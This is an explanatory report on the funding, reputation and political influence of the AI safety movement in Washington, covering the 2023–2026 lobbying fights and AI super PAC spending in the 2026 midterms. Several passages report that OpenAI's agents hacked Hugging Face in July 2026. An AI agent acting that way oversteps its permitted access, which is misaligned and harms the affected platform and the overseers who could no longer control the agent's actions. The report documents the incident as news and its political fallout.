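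Levine gave Bordelon the standard reply that rules for the most powerful models affect only the companies rich enough to build them. Who is right depends on how a law is written. Raji's argument is strong if the law applies to every developer. Exempting small developers spares most startups the cost of complying, but a company about to outgrow the exemption would still have to meet requirements that its older rivals met with more money.

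The companies' positions only partly fit the accusation. In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urged Congress to license advanced AI developers, while Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark opposed licensing because it looked like "picking winners". Two years later, Anthropic was the only major AI lab to endorse California's SB 53, which OpenAI's policy staff lobbied against, according to *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025). The law sets safety reporting requirements for large AI companies, including Anthropic, so it is a poor example of a rule designed to burden startups.

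After SB 53 passed, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made the accusation famous. On October 14, 2025, he responded to an essay in which Clark described his fears of AI. Sacks wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). A week later, Dario Amodei stressed his agreement with Vice President JD Vance about AI's benefits in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). Zeff observed that a truly sophisticated strategy would probably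 avoid making an enemy of the federal government.

In August 2026, Sacks was still arguing that Anthropic wanted rules only it could easily meet, to shut out startups and open-source developers, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). Anthropic has a commercial interest in how governments regulate its competitors, and nobody outside the company can rule out that this affects its views. Sacks has an interest too, since he says he is defending startups and his venture capital firm, Craft Ventures, invests in them.

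When the accusation first arose, Moskovitz stood to gain if Anthropic did. He told Politico in 2023 that any returns would go to philanthropy, and in 2025 he moved his Anthropic stake, by then worth roughly $500 million, to his charity. In October 2026, Coefficient Giving and the couple's foundation announced that by default they would keep no stake in the AI companies they invest in. They donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that they do not profit from the policies their grantees recommend. These steps answer the charge of personal profit, but friendships, marriages and former jobs still connect the funder to the company.

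### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025, Sacks widened the accusation from one company to the whole field. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports his claim that public distrust of AI came from a $1 billion campaign by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires. He drew on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of organizations concerned with existential risk and traced much of their money to Moskovitz, Tallinn, Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Weiss-Blatt concluded that the movement was top-down rather than grassroots.

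The billion-dollar figure is about right if it combines Open Philanthropy's $330 million by October 2023, Coefficient's totals for 2024 and 2025, and what the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave before 2026, although the fund also supports some other causes. The word "campaign" is misleading, because Coefficient's largest recent grants went to research organizations, and it has funded far more study of AI than advertising about it. Some of the field's money does pay for persuasion. Coefficient invites applications from media projects, and the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit worried about AI, funds people who make online content about the risks.

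There is little evidence that any of this made Americans distrust AI. Sacks cited polling in which 83 percent of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent in the United States. But the two countries differ in their media, politics and recent economic growth, so philanthropy is one of many possible explanations for the gap. Coefficient's spending more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, while Pew's measure of concern hardly moved. Other polls did turn more negative, so the timing is inconclusive.

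What people worry about is better evidence of whether donors manufactured the public's fears. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes in support of effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people fear cheating, bias and job losses, which are not what the billionaires talk about. Polls support him, with extinction ranking well below jobs and privacy. If donors had manufactured these fears, extinction should be near the top.

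Adelstein also called the network "more fragmented and less sinister" than its critics believe. He and Weiss-Blatt can both be right, because organizations that disagree with one another may still depend on the same few donors. Adelstein pointed out that rich people's belief in a risk is no argument against the risk, but the donors' wealth still matters when asking whether AI safety groups speak for anyone besides their funders.

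That autumn Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, told safety advocates to talk to people who use and sell AI in the real world. Krishnan had been a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, one of the main funders of Leading the Future.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI pursued its suspicions through an existing lawsuit. Elon Musk, who helped found the company and now runs a competitor, had sued it for abandoning its nonprofit mission. In that case, OpenAI sent subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over documents or testify, to at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). One went to The Midas Project, a watchdog group whose only employee was its founder, Tyler Johnston. He learned of the subpoena when his roommate texted that a man was at their door with legal papers, as Field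 (2025) recounts in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*.

OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, said it was suspicious that, after Musk sued the company, several organizations had opposed its restructuring. Encode, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, had filed a brief supporting Musk's case. Kwon wanted to know who was funding such groups and whether they were coordinating. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, asked whether their backers owned shares in competitors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

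These are fair questions to ask of groups that claim to defend the public interest, and Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic shows why someone might ask them. The evidence of a link to Musk was much weaker. OpenAI had noticed that the head of one group, CANI, lived in a house owned by Tesla Place, LLC. The company belonged to an elderly couple who had named it after the street, which used to be Tesla Street.

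The groups denied any connection to Musk or to Meta, whose chief executive was also mentioned in OpenAI's requests. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which had not received a subpoena, told Zeff that much of the AI safety community is highly critical of Musk's own AI company. The list of targets is also evidence against a single AI safety conspiracy. It included the San Francisco Foundation, a local charity that argued OpenAI had built up its assets for a charitable purpose and should use them for one.

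OpenAI also asked Encode for its communications about SB 53, a law that OpenAI had lobbied against and that had no obvious bearing on Musk's lawsuit. The company had a great deal of money at stake in the restructuring that these groups opposed. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and acknowledged that saying so might put his career at risk. Many nonprofit leaders would speak to Zeff only anonymously because they feared retaliation.

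### The fortunes on the industry's side

AI safety's accusers are backed by far more money than its donors have. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 billion OpenAI Foundation has other nonprofits on edge* describes an organization with about seven times the fortune of nearly $19 billion that Politico attributed to Moskovitz in 2023. All but one of the foundation's board members also sit on the company's board. By the time Politico's article appeared, Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, about 40 times what Open Philanthropy had spent on AI risk up to then. Most of that money went into building products, but the industry also spent money on influence. By autumn 2025, the industry-backed group Leading the Future had raised more than $100 million to spend on elections.

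How rich AI safety looks depends on what it is compared with. Open Philanthropy's network seemed overwhelmingly well funded and organized to Raji, whose allies were civil rights and consumer groups, but it is small next to the companies it wants to regulate.

The two sides' money is also becoming harder to separate. Anthropic and OpenAI have been planning to go public. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees together hold about $370 billion for philanthropy, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Smith expects Coefficient, a favorite of Anthropic's executives, to be one of the two main channels for that money. Berger insists Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation".

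Future donors may therefore owe their fortunes to the companies that their grantees are supposed to keep in check. After OpenAI's agents hacked the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI called in two outside groups to investigate. One of them, Redwood Research, depends on Coefficient's grants. TNW points out that if AI companies lose value, the budget for scrutinizing them will shrink too. If they gain value, critics will find it easier to argue that AI safety is a project of the AI industry's own billionaires.

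## What does the elite image do to AI safety's standing in Washington?

AI safety's elite image has given its opponents in Washington a ready argument, but there is little evidence that it has greatly reduced the field's access. To some extent, officials have discounted advice because of who paid for it, suspected a hidden agenda, treated safety as the other party's cause, and found its advocates strange. But most of the evidence that this did damage is anecdote and opinion, while there is clear evidence that donors' money put experts into offices that wanted them. In 2025 and 2026, the field's standing seems to have depended more on who ran the White House and what AI systems had just done than on its image.

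### The culture clash of 2023

Brendan Bordelon's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* (Politico, 2023) is the fullest account of how insiders saw the field. It describes effective altruists bringing talk of extinction to a city used to practical disputes about copyright, racial profiling and jobs. They were mostly young, white and male, many came from top universities, and some shared a group house. Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher at Rutgers University, called the movement a "cult". Roel Dobbe, who studies the safety of engineered systems at Delft University of Technology, had stopped calling his own work "AI safety" because the term had become "a tainted word".

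Members of Congress were milder. Senator Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, said the technology field did not often reflect the country's diversity, and he worried more about AI already in use, such as software that screens résumés. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, believed people who warned of extinction were sincere but wondered why so few of them asked him to regulate facial recognition. Neither said he had ignored advice because of its source.

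As in Bordelon's October article, the harshest critics were mostly researchers with other priorities in AI or biosecurity. Several spoke anonymously because they depended on funders linked to the movement. Their main complaint was again that the movement had too much influence, and one called its spread through Washington "an epic infiltration". The RAND Corporation, an Open Philanthropy grantee, was crucial in drafting President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. Some in Congress worried about RAND's ties, but it was still in the running for a federal grant for AI safety research. The article is good evidence that some insiders disliked the movement, but it also describes the movement as succeeding.

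The law professor Kevin Frazier argued in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* (2024) that the AI safety community was hard to dismiss as insular, because it drew on several countries and professions and included people who build AI for a living. That is a fair answer to the charge that the community is a sect, but it doesn't address Booker's point, since a group can span many professions and still include few people from the communities he had in mind.

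Cultural distance has also been a problem on the right. According to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*, Humans First, a populist campaign against AI companies, grew out of a project that the Center for AI Safety set up with early funding from Open Philanthropy. The conservative activist Amy Kremer told the newspaper that the arrangement was a great idea in theory but could not work, because the left and the right "operate in completely different ways", down to their vocabulary. Not everyone accepted this explanation, according to the newspaper.

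### What a funded expert gives a busy office

Why would an office accept help from people it finds odd? Lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them, and offices seek out think tanks that have no campaign money to give and no members to mobilize. Political scientists long thought of lobbying as a way to buy votes or change minds, but neither theory easily explains these patterns.

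Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, offered another explanation. Influencing a policy takes work, and legislators care about several policies but never have enough staff time for all of them. A lobbyist who supplies research, political intelligence and labor lets a sympathetic legislator do more about the lobbyist's issue. This help raises the limit on what the office can get done without changing the legislator's preferences.

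Suppose a senator favors licensing AI developers, and writing the bill would take 200 hours. If the office's technology aide can spare 10 hours a week, the bill takes 20 weeks, and more urgent work may well push it aside. A fellow who adds 40 hours a week cuts the time to four weeks. The fellow helps the senator write a bill the senator already supported, but would be no use to a senator who opposes licensing.

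Fellows help an office in much the same way lobbyists do, though they are not lobbyists. Congressional aides are 27 years old on average, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026), and in 2023 few people in Washington could explain advanced AI. The Horizon Institute could offer people with that knowledge free of charge because Moskovitz and Tuna were paying. Their foundation, Good Ventures, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, about four times its original funding, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

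If Hall and Deardorff are right, an elite image should matter most with undecided or hostile members of Congress and do little harm among allies, who want the help and don't need persuading. The theory also gives some support to critics who work on bias and privacy. Subsidizing an office's work can change what Congress does without changing anyone's mind, because an office that spends its time on a licensing bill has less left for bias and privacy.

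### The industry's lobbyists

Technology people who disagreed with effective altruism were starting to get funding and organizations to argue their side in 2023, although Robin Hanson, an economist and former effective altruist, told Politico that year that they had none. Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* counted 3,410 hirings of lobbyists to work on AI in 2023, up from 1,552 the year before. These hirings involved 2,136 people, since several clients may hire the same lobbyist. The number of organizations lobbying on AI nearly tripled in 2023, to 460, and then barely grew in 2024, according to ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*. Politico also reported in December 2023 that technology giants such as Google and Microsoft were funding key congressional staffers in the AI debate.

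The effect became visible in 2024, when Politico described a loosely coordinated campaign led by IBM and Meta, which also included the chipmaker Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. Its members argued that AI was more a business opportunity than an existential danger, and that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China. Some lawmakers softened their warnings. Lieu, who had said he was "freaked out" by advanced AI in 2023, now said he would need to know exactly what harm a law was meant to stop. Representative Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who chaired the House's AI task force, had spent months talking with IBM and its allies. He called licensing "the wrong path" and said his colleagues had become more realistic about the risks, which did not include "an army of evil robots".

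The lobbyists may deserve some of the credit, but the timing doesn't prove it. Lieu had already told Politico in late 2023 that he was unsure whether AI posed such a threat. His objection in 2024 was also about evidence, not who funded the warnings. In July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, Lieu introduced an AI Kill Switch Act and said the danger was "no longer theoretical", according to The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*. The incident seems to have influenced him more than advocates on either side had.

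Industry spending on AI lobbying has kept growing, reaching a record $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power* (2026). Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026) reports that one in four lobbyists worked on AI by early 2026. Not all of the $130 million went to opposing AI safety, since it includes lobbying by Anthropic and by many companies with narrower aims.

Andreessen Horowitz's access is strong evidence that wealth alone does not discredit advice in Washington. *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports, citing current and former aides, that senior White House officials and Republican congressional aides regularly make their first outside call to the firm when they consider a move that could affect AI companies. Its founders are Silicon Valley billionaires, just as Moskovitz is, but they are on better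 terms with the party in power.

### How "safety" became a partisan word

In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" (Tech Brew, 2025). Days later, the policy writer Anton Leicht argued in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* that the field's approach in Washington no longer worked.

Leicht argues that in 2023 officials in Washington knew little about AI and admitted it, so an expert who explained the technology well could add a warning and get a hearing. There is some evidence of a similar lack of knowledge outside Washington. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed about 500 local elected officials in 2022 and again in 2023, and 52 percent felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. By 2025, Leicht thought,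 politicians had formed opinions and no longer felt they needed experts to explain AI to them. They or their aides could also look up which side an expert had taken on SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Advice that used to seem neutral had come to look like advocacy, and it reminded Republicans of Biden.

Many advocates hoped to avoid this problem by talking about "AI security" instead. Leicht joked about Saul, head of AI safety, returning to Congress as Paul, head of AI security, with the same proposals. Aides would recognize him and ask what had changed, and "security sounds great to Republicans" would not be a good answer. Leicht argued that a new name would work only if the movement gave up some of its old policies.

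Leicht also blamed an earlier choice by effective altruists to build an elite movement with little to offer the public. Without vocal public support, AI safety needed a party to champion it and had none. Republicans associated it with Democrats closely enough to punish it, but Democrats hardly defended it.

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the Trump administration later renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Neither of the following explanations for the new names involves billionaire donors. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations", according to Tech Policy Press' *From Safety to Security*. The Center for AI Policy, an AI safety lobbying group, suggested in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* that some people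 had come to think "safety" included emotional harm, a highly partisan subject.

Leicht's account of how officials react is plausible, but he argues from experience and doesn't name an official who recognized a rebranded advocate and dismissed the advice. The best-documented case of someone losing influence because of their associations came a year later. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead CAISI. The administration pushed him out after four days because of his ties to Anthropic, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. A department official didn't give that reason, but thanked Burns and said the department had decided to go in a different direction, The Daily Signal reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026).

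If the first account is right, AI safety lost a well-placed ally because of Burns's background. But the objection was to one company, Anthropic, which the White House's AI adviser had spent months attacking, so the case doesn't show how officials treat AI safety researchers with no connection to it.

Members of Congress have also divided by party. Anusha Mathur sorted 256 members by their public statements and bills for NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI* (June 2026). Nearly 70 percent of the Republicans were generally positive about AI, and nearly 60 percent of the Democrats were generally critical. Mathur acknowledged that the sorting was subjective, and about a dozen Democrats moved from "critical" to "mixed" after she asked members whether she had placed them correctly. In 2024, by contrast, 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats on the House task force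 all backed the same 85 recommendations.

Representative Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, traced the change to Trump's decision at the start of his term to take a hands-off approach. Other Democrats talked about jobs, data centers and children, while Republicans talked about China and innovation. The elite image may have made the split worse, but a president's position is usually enough to divide the parties.

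### What aides think, and what they think voters want

Surveys of policymakers and staff suggest that AI safety's elite image has not turned Congress against regulating AI. The research firm Penta surveyed 2,060 federal policymakers, senior staff and other opinion leaders between February and April 2026. Its *What June 2 Tells Us About AI in the Next Congress* (2026) reports that 51 percent put AI among the three areas most in need of more federal regulation, compared with 34 percent for cryptocurrency. HillFaith's *Congressional Aides Nearly Unanimous Feds Should Regulate AI* reports that 77 percent of surveyed aides in Republican offices and 96 percent in Democratic ones thought government, not private industry, should regulate AI. Preempting state laws is one of the industry's main goals, but only 37 percent of aides wanted federal rules alone, according to HillFaith's *Most Congressional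 Aides Want Fed/State Mix of AI Regs*.

None of these surveys asked aides what they thought of AI safety groups, their donors or effective altruism. Someone who wants rules on chatbots or privacy may still distrust people who warn of extinction. Researchers could settle much of this by giving aides the same policy memo, attributing it at random to a university, an industry group or a nonprofit that Moskovitz funds, and asking how much they trust it. Without such an experiment, claims about how much the image hurts rest on the impressions of people who work in Washington.

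Congressional offices can also miss public concern for reasons unrelated to AI safety's image. For *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018) surveyed 101 chiefs of staff, legislative directors and other top aides from 91 offices in August 2016. They asked the aides to guess what percentage of people in their district or state supported each of five policies, and compared the guesses with estimates built from large opinion surveys. The guesses were poor, with 91 percent of aides underestimating support for background checks on gun sales and 78 percent underestimating support for limits on carbon dioxide.

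Experience in Congress did not make aides more accurate about constituents' views, and a close race rarely did. Republican aides who expected their boss to win by only two points were still off by about 43 points on background checks. Contact with interest groups mattered more. Aides who relied heavily on business and conservative groups made larger errors than aides who relied on unions and other membership groups. In an experiment within the survey, aides judged letters from businesses to be more representative of constituents' views than letters from ordinary constituents.

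Another experiment tested whether campaign money changes what aides think. Half of the aides saw four statements about who had recently given them a new perspective on a policy. The other half saw the same four plus "a group that provided campaign contributions to my Member". Aides reported only how many statements were true, so they didn't have to reveal whether the one about contributors was among them. The averages were 2.84 and 3.30, which implies that about 45 percent of aides agreed with the extra statement. With so few respondents, the true share could be anywhere from zero to nearly all.

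The study has other limits. Fewer than one in ten of the aides the researchers contacted took part. Most of the business groups were conservative and most of the membership groups liberal, so the results can't show whether the larger errors were associated with business contact or with ideology.

Aides who hear mostly from AI companies may underestimate how many constituents want AI regulated, but nobody seems to have tested this. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues also found that aides project their own opinions onto constituents, and most aides now favor regulation themselves, which should raise their estimates of constituents' support. Aides weren't obviously wrong about how important AI is to voters, either. In April 2026, few aides expected AI to be a top issue for voters, and few voters were naming it as one.

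The study does help explain why AI safety's structure is a handicap. Offices log the calls, emails and letters they receive and tally them by bill, and aides said in interviews that these tallies often influence their recommendations on how to vote. A think tank with excellent experts and no members can help a sympathetic office write a bill, but it adds nothing to the tallies and so can't show a reluctant office that constituents care.

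### From hand-wringing to hearings

Congress began to take advanced AI more seriously while the White House was still hostile. In mid-2025, Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* described growing interest among lawmakers and prominent Democrats. It considered the mood more grounded than in 2023, but acknowledged that this might be wishful thinking.

The shift was clearer by April 2026, after Anthropic restricted access to a model called Mythos because of its hacking abilities. At a House roundtable that month, Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether the country might be "engineering our own destruction", according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article on the website of Rep. Dave Min's office. Panelist Mark Beall, the former Pentagon official now with the advocacy group AI Policy Network, warned that the country could lose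 its competitive edge if Congress neglected national security concerns about AI. Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, told members that AI would not kill them but that the government should seriously fund safety research.

By June, David Sacks had left his post as White House AI adviser and Sriram Krishnan was about to leave. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried about what Mythos could do to the financial system, and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was receptive, which helped reopen lines of communication with Anthropic, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council continued Sacks's work on preemption, so the administration had not completely reversed its position. But within two months of Burns's removal, Anthropic, his former employer, had regained some access to the White House, though it was as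 elite as before.

AI safety advocates gained more access to Congress in September, when the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and said his colleagues believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* recounts what Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told Intelligencer about a meeting he had planned that month with one representative. About six came, and they asked how much time was left and what they should do. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, had become worried after reading the book Soares wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. In 2023, Politico had used Yudkowsky, who thought stopping AI was worth the risk of nuclear war, as its example of how extreme the movement could be.

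A Senate subcommittee then held a hearing on rogue AI. The witnesses included Daniel Kokotajlo, a well-known forecaster of AI catastrophe, as well as Chris Painter of METR and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, two organizations that test AI models for dangerous behavior. An observer whom Mowshowitz quotes found the senators well informed and the mood bipartisan. One senator asked whether Congress should ban AI systems from building their own successors.

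Soares, Mowshowitz and the observer all want Congress to act, so their descriptions of its mood may be too optimistic. The witness list for a Senate panel is stronger evidence. Leicht had argued that officials would discount safety experts whose affiliations they knew, but the panel invited some of the best-known people in the field. He had also acknowledged that a serious accident or misuse of AI might revive the cause, and the Hugging Face attack nearly fit that description.

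Suspicion of AI safety grew along with its access in Washington. In October, The Stanford Review alleged that effective altruists had planned a campaign to exploit the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation. It pointed to an open letter in which 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to slow automated AI development. Two nonprofits had helped organize the letter, and the Review traced their leaders and funders to effective altruism through grants, past jobs, political donations and an internet forum account. Although these links show that the people involved moved in the same circles and sometimes shared funders, they don't show that anyone planned the response in advance, and the attack itself was OpenAI's failure.

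Some reformers distrust all AI money in politics but still prefer the safety side's. In The New Republic's article *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*, Colin McGlynn of Demand Progress Action says he would rather there were no AI super PACs, but since they exist, he wants some of the money to support regulation.

In July, Leicht warned in *The Flood* that employees of AI companies would soon have fortunes to spend on AI policy, but only a handful of advocacy groups in Washington to give them to, most of which think alike. He argued that if the money reaches politicians through so few groups, it will look suspicious and provoke a backlash, and it could discredit the whole issue. He wanted donors to build a wider range of organizations first, so that candidates with different politics could find one they were willing to work with.

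## What did AI money do in the 2026 elections?

Political groups focused on AI spent between $72 million and $117 million on the 2026 elections, depending on what one counts. The money drew attention to AI, but there is little evidence that it decided who won. In the most expensive fight, an industry-backed network spent $8 million to defeat a New York candidate who had helped write an AI safety law. Other groups spent at least twice as much to elect him, but he lost to a rival who had co-sponsored the same law. In November's closest races, a candidate's party predicted the result better than which side of the AI debate had paid for the ads.

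### Two networks, one model

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with a plan borrowed from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the plan as building a very large fund, using it to punish candidates who oppose the industry's preferred rules, and giving to allies and possible allies in both parties. In 2024, a Fairshake affiliate spent more than $40 million to help defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. Defeating one opponent may persuade many other politicians to leave the industry alone. Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's two leaders, used to be Fairshake's spokesperson, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026).

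The network's largest donors are Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and Greg and Anna Brockman, who together gave another $25 million (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*). The network supports Democrats through Think Big and Republicans through American Mission. A nonprofit called Build American AI can run issue ads without naming its donors.

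The ads are not always about AI. Before the Texas primary in March, American Mission ran an ad promoting the Republican Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior". The ad praised technology investment as a way to "defeat China" but never explicitly mentioned AI (The Texas Tribune, 2026).

Public First began a few months later to counter Leading the Future. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, leads it with the Republican Chris Stewart. It also has separate arms for Democrats (Jobs and Democracy) and Republicans (Defending Our Values). It promises to back politicians who push for AI rules when the industry spends against them. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, also wants to make AI a standard campaign topic, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026).

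Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. In its July announcement, Anthropic (2026) said nobody may use either gift to influence a candidate's election, and said it wanted to "raise the salience" of the policy debate. The gifts can still help campaigns indirectly, because a nonprofit with $40 million for public education can spend more of its other money on politics. Dario Amodei and some of Anthropic's researchers also gave directly to the network's super PACs. Few people will notice the legal distinction between funding public education and funding candidates. Bloomberg Government (2026) headlined its story on the first gift *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety*.

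The networks' policies are closer than their ads suggest. Both support some guardrails and want to protect children online, according to an article posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. They differ most on preemption, which Leading the Future wants. Anthropic (2026) said in February that Public First Action opposes it unless Congress passes stronger safeguards.

### The fight over Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who used to work for the software company Palantir, co-sponsored the state's RAISE Act. The law requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards. In October 2025 he entered the Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler in New York's 12th congressional district, according to KBIA's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections*. The district covers central Manhattan and is so Democratic that the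 primary winner will almost certainly win the seat.

Leading the Future announced in November that it would stop Bores because of the RAISE Act. An early ad warned of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules". By February 19 the network had spent $1.1 million attacking him, and Public First's Democratic arm had entered the race with $450,000 in support, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026).

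By the primary on June 23, Leading the Future had spent about $8.1 million against Bores. Estimates of what Public First spent for him range from $12 million, in reporting that week, to $15 million, in later counts. Other groups supporting him included You Can Push Back, a super PAC started by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen, and Dream NYC, funded by staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street. In all, AI safety groups put $19 million behind Bores, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026).

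Bores lost by a few thousand votes to Micah Lasher, another assembly member, who won the five-way race with 39 percent of the vote. Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and unlike Bores he supported a moratorium on new data centers. In his victory speech he told the "two big AI companies" that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you".

Carson called the result "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory", according to Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*. In his view, the race had shown how much money AI safety could raise and had made the issue more salient. Public First Action's own figures support the point about fundraising. A week after the primary, the group said it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised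 $80 million* (2026).

The industry's network also became less threatening. A person familiar with its strategy told Politico that it was unlikely to attack another candidate on that scale. Greg Brockman dropped plans to give a second $25 million after OpenAI employees objected, NDTV Profit reports. In October, the investor Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. That month, OpenAI's Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

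Nathan Calvin of the nonprofit Encode went further than Carson. He told Axios, for *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks and that the backlash brought him within reach of the seat. This is hard to check because Bores's supporters were spending more than twice as much to promote him as Leading the Future was spending to attack him. That much advertising would probably have made him better known even without a backlash.

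In the race Bores lost, spending against him or for his main rival, Lasher, nearly equaled what AI safety groups spent on him. Former mayor Michael Bloomberg gave $10 million in support of Lasher, and Leading the Future's $8 million brought the total to about $18 million.

Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, was unimpressed by Carson's argument. "You only need to spin when you don't succeed," he told Politico. But he thought Leading the Future had failed too, since the district had still elected someone who wanted to regulate AI. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House who was about to join OpenAI, suggested it wasn't "crazy" to argue that the network should have backed Bores, because Lasher's moratorium could hurt the industry more.

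The result doesn't establish that voters rejected both companies, as Lasher's speech suggested. Lasher was expected to win anyway, and 61 percent of voters chose someone else, many of them the candidate with the most AI money behind him. The evidence fits a more ordinary explanation, that a favorite with a wealthy supporter beat a challenger whom AI money had helped make famous. Still, Leading the Future had set out to show that regulating AI could end a political career, and the race put Lasher, one of the RAISE Act's sponsors, on the way to Congress.

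Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, who also wrote AI laws in their states, joined him in November, winning House seats with Public First's help.

### How much did they spend?

Published totals differ by tens of millions of dollars, mainly because they cover different things:

| Total ($ million) | What it covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 50.7 | The two main networks, primaries only | Sledge |
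| 72.3 | All AI-focused super PACs, for or against federal candidates, to November 6 | Gage |
| 79 | AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate races | Sataua |
| At least 117 | The two main networks' midterm spending, partly by their own account | NDTV Profit |

The $72.3 million figure comes from Transformer's tracker, which uses federal filings, and the $79 million figure comes from Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White. Part of the difference comes from South Carolina's Senate race, where Transformer's tracker shows $3.2 million of industry money for the Republican, Darline Graham, and White's shows $4.8 million.

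The largest total combines the $63 million Public First says it spent with at least $54 million from Leading the Future. It is $45 million higher than Transformer's figure despite covering fewer groups, so much of it probably went to things that federal candidate filings leave out, such as issue ads and state races. For example, Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida.

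Fundraising announcements are even less reliable. In April, Leading the Future said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Federal filings through March showed $75.5 million. Money held by affiliates may account for some of the gap, but NDTV Profit describes the $140 million as "committed", and commitments can fall through, as Brockman's second gift did.

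In Transformer's data, super PACs that favor stricter AI rules spent $44.4 million on candidates, while those on the industry's side, which favor lighter rules, spent $27.9 million. AI safety groups and their populist allies therefore can't blame their election losses on being outspent by AI super PACs.

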